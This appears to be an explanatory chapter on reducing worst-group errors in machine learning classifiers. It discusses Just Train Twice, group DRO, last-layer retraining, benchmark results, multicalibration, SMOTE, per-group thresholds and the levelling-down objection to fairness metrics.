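Labelling every training example by group is expensive. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a model's mistakes in place of these labels. They train a first model briefly, so that it learns mostly the easy patterns, and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on the same data with those examples repeated many times.

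On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of its mistakes but only 1.2% of the training pictures, so repeating the mistakes gave them much more influence on the second model. The method presumably works less well when many labels are wrong, because a good first model's correct predictions will be counted as mistakes on mislabelled examples, and the second model will then train on those examples repeatedly.

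Even when training uses no group labels, the developer still needs them to choose how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it gets wrong. When the researchers chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set, the method's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. When they chose by average accuracy, it was 62.5% and 40.6%. A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, about 120 pictures, was enough to choose good settings, but with a twentieth, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.

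### Scores on shared benchmarks

The table, from Kirichenko and colleagues, gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The scores come from networks that were standard between 2019 and 2022.

| | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data with group labels | None | Validation | Training and validation | Validation |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
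| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

The gains from last-layer retraining look large partly because the baseline is weak. When Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and chose among them by worst-group accuracy, standard training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Careful tuning with group labels may therefore account for more than half of the gain on Waterbirds and about four-fifths on CelebA.

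Recent papers still use these datasets, and their improvements tend to be smaller. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) compares ways of combining several models' predictions. On CivilComments, the method it proposes had a worst-group accuracy 2.0 points higher than that of distributionally robust optimisation. Another experiment gradually shifted the test data away from the training data. With no shift, the new method was slightly less accurate than the combination that minimised average loss (77.6% against 78.5%), but at the largest shift it was more accurate (72.0% against 67.1%).

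*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests what happens when the makeup of a minority group changes, for instance when its waterbirds belong to different species. Most existing methods lost much of their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a method called PDE scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original data, but its score fell by about 34.7% when the group changed. A high score for a group can therefore depend on which members of that group the benchmark includes.

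### Where the gains disappear

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. In their main test, the algorithms had no group labels for training or validation, so methods that normally balance groups balanced classes instead. Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for standard training, 60.1% for Just Train Twice, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for last-layer retraining.

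The results behind those averages varied widely by dataset. Last-layer retraining beat standard training by 34 points on the CheXpert X-rays, 20 on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 11 on a set of X-rays from several sites. On the other eight datasets, it was about half a point worse on average.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of imbalance. They separately balanced the data for training the last layer and for training the rest of the network, then compared the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of standard training.

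| Main problem in the dataset | Change from balancing the last layer | Change from balancing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Group imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Groups absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The repairs therefore helped least with the problems closest to representation bias.

Some of the large gains may also come mainly from a change in the decision threshold. Each group in this benchmark usually combines an attribute with a label, such as sick women, so worst-group accuracy often measures sensitivity in one group. Suppose a model finds 50 of 100 sick patients and wrongly flags 20 of 900 healthy ones. Its accuracy on the sick group is 50% and its precision is 71%. With a lower threshold, it might find 85 and wrongly flag 135, raising accuracy on the worse group to 85% but cutting precision to 39%. Yang and colleagues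 found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. A hospital with few follow-up appointments might prefer the higher threshold.

Model selection explains other disappointing results. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, choosing models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Yang and colleagues found that models can be chosen without group labels, by comparing their accuracy on the label each gets wrong most often. On six datasets, this rule gave a worst-group accuracy averaging 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when models were chosen by overall accuracy. The rule works because the worst groups in these benchmarks usually share a rare label. It would be less useful for a speech system that fails on one accent,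 where no label identifies the speakers.

Later methods have reduced the need for group labels but not removed it. *ProME* (2026) needs none for training but uses a labelled validation set to choose among candidate models. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reuses nine of Yang and colleagues' datasets and reports a test without subgroup labels. It lists a worst-group accuracy of 48.0% for standard training on one of these datasets, Living17, whereas Yang and colleagues list 27.7%. An improvement over 27.7% could therefore come from a better baseline.

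All the methods that use group labels also require someone to have identified the right groups. A developer could not have balanced images of collapsed lungs by whether they showed a chest drain before a radiologist noticed the problem. Overlapping groups are another problem, because group DRO assumes that each example belongs to exactly one group. CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups, so researchers trained group DRO on four coarser groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of eight identities.

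### Multicalibration

In 2018, Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a repair for many overlapping groups. A model is multicalibrated if its probabilities are accurate within every group on a chosen list. For a tolerance $\alpha$, every sufficiently large group $S$ and every predicted risk $v$,

$$\left|E[\,y-p(x)\mid x\in S,\ p(x)=v\,]\right|\le\alpha.$$

In practice, $v$ is a narrow range of predictions. The correction loop searches for a group and a range where this rule fails, shifts those predictions by their average error, and repeats until it finds no more violations.

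Suppose a model gives 800 patients a risk of 20%, and the list contains everyone, women, and people over 60. The patients fall equally into four kinds:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or under | 10% become ill | 20% become ill |
| Over 60 | 20% become ill | 30% become ill |

The model is calibrated overall, but 25% of women become ill, so the first correction raises every woman's prediction to 25%. The people over 60 with a prediction of 25% are all women, and 30% of them become ill, so the second correction raises their prediction to 30%. Only younger women are still at 25%, and their true rate is 20%, so the loop has to correct women again. Further corrections produce the right prediction for all four combinations of sex and age group.

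The loop must stop, because each correction reduces the mean squared error by $md^2$, where $m$ is the share of all patients whose predictions change and $d$ is the size of the change. The first correction changes half the predictions by 0.05, which reduces the error by 0.00125. The error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so if every correction changes the predictions for at least 1% of patients by at least 0.05, there can be at most $1/(0.01\times0.05^2)=40{,}000$ corrections, and usually far fewer.

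The amount of data needed depends mostly on how small the groups are. Measuring a 20% risk from 100 patients gives a standard error of 4 points, which is barely enough to notice a 5-point error. With ten ranges of predicted risk and 100 patients in each, a group needs about 1,000 members. If the group makes up 5% of the data, the developer needs about 20,000 cases in total. Adding more groups requires much less additional data, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The loop chooses each check based on earlier results, so it can start correcting chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with a technique from privacy research that hides some detail of the data from the loop.

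Multicalibration doesn't equalise sensitivity or false positive rates, and it can't correct wrong labels. The benefit may also be small if the original model is already well calibrated. In a large 2024 comparison, Dutch Hansen and colleagues found that models that were well calibrated overall were often nearly multicalibrated already, while poorly calibrated models gained more.

### New data, synthetic data, thresholds and refusal

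Only new data from the right people can reveal patterns that the existing data lack, but collecting it is slow and expensive. Alloula and colleagues suggest using their measure of separation to decide which groups to prioritise, but they warn that a precise target such as 35% women would be unreliable. Some of the additional data can also come from outside the task. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy improved consistently when they started from networks trained on larger and more varied image collections.

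Synthetic examples are cheaper. SMOTE, a method that Nitesh Chawla and colleagues published in 2002, takes a scarce example $x_i$ and a similar one $x_j$ and creates a new one between them:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+u(x_j-x_i),\qquad 0\le u\le 1.$$

Given one patient aged 60 with a blood pressure of 150 and another aged 70 with a blood pressure of 170, $u=0.3$ produces a synthetic patient aged 63 with a blood pressure of 156. This fills in the space between known cases, but it can't show what patients outside that space are like. Modern image generators can produce more varied examples, and in 2024 Ira Ktena and colleagues reported that adding such images made medical classifiers more accurate and narrowed gaps between groups. A generator trained on images of few people from a group may still depict them poorly, so developers should test on real cases.

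Setting a separate threshold for each group requires no retraining. In the original blood-test example, separate cut-offs reduced both groups' error rates to 5%. In other cases, changing the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for another. DeepDerm's AUROC on the darkest skin was 0.50, so a threshold that found 80% of the cancers there would probably also flag about 80% of the harmless growths. The law may also forbid separate thresholds. For example, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

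If a developer has no test data for a group, the safest choice may be not to use the model on that group, depending on how good the alternative is. If the model would miss 30% of cases in the group, not using it protects patients when doctors miss 20% but harms them when doctors miss 40%. Nobody knows which is true without a test, which is a reason to run one while doctors continue to make the decisions. Letting the model abstain on uncertain cases is a poor substitute. Erik Jones and colleagues found in 2021 that this can widen gaps between groups, because a model may be wrong with high confidence about the group it serves worst.

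### The levelling-down objection

A developer can close a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off. In the first section's example, a model found 76 of 90 sick men and 4 of 10 sick women. If the developer changed the model so that it missed 40 more of the sick men, its sensitivity would be 40% for both sexes. The model would then satisfy equal opportunity, but no woman would be better off.

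Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that much work on fair machine learning permits or encourages narrowing gaps by making results worse for some or all groups, because it measures fairness only by the difference between groups. Philosophers raise the same objection to the view that equality is good in itself. In 2022, Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found in experiments that existing fairness methods for image classifiers mostly narrowed gaps by reducing performance for every group, especially the best-served. Their own method, which adds synthetic examples using a technique related to SMOTE, improved results for the disadvantaged groups.

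The objection is strongest against rules that require only equal error rates. Harming the better-served group doesn't improve group DRO's objective unless it helps the worst-served one, and each correction in multicalibration reduces overall squared error on the data it uses. But group DRO can still impose a large loss on one group for a small gain to another, as in the noisier blood test. Such losses aren't inevitable. Pan and colleagues found that data mixes that produced higher average accuracy across groups also tended to produce higher worst-group accuracy and smaller gaps.

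Defenders of equal rates can reply that some benefits are limited. If a clinic has 100 places for extra care, giving a place to a patient in one group means refusing someone else, and a fairer division may have to leave the better-served group with fewer. This reply doesn't apply to a missed diagnosis that helps nobody. They can also reply that a rule about gaps pressures companies to improve. After *Gender Shades*, companies cut their error rates for darker-skinned women without making results noticeably worse for lighter-skinned men. A regulator who accepted any way of closing the gap would have put less pressure on them to improve.

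Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards for every group instead. If a hospital required a sensitivity of at least 75%, the example model would pass for men and fail for women, and lowering its sensitivity for men would not help it pass. The developers would have to improve the model for women or lower the threshold for them and accept more false positives. A minimum standard still allows a gap between groups, so a model with a sensitivity of 95% for men and 76% for women would pass. A hospital that objects to that gap can raise the minimum, if it has tested the model on enough women with the disease to know whether it meets the new standard.
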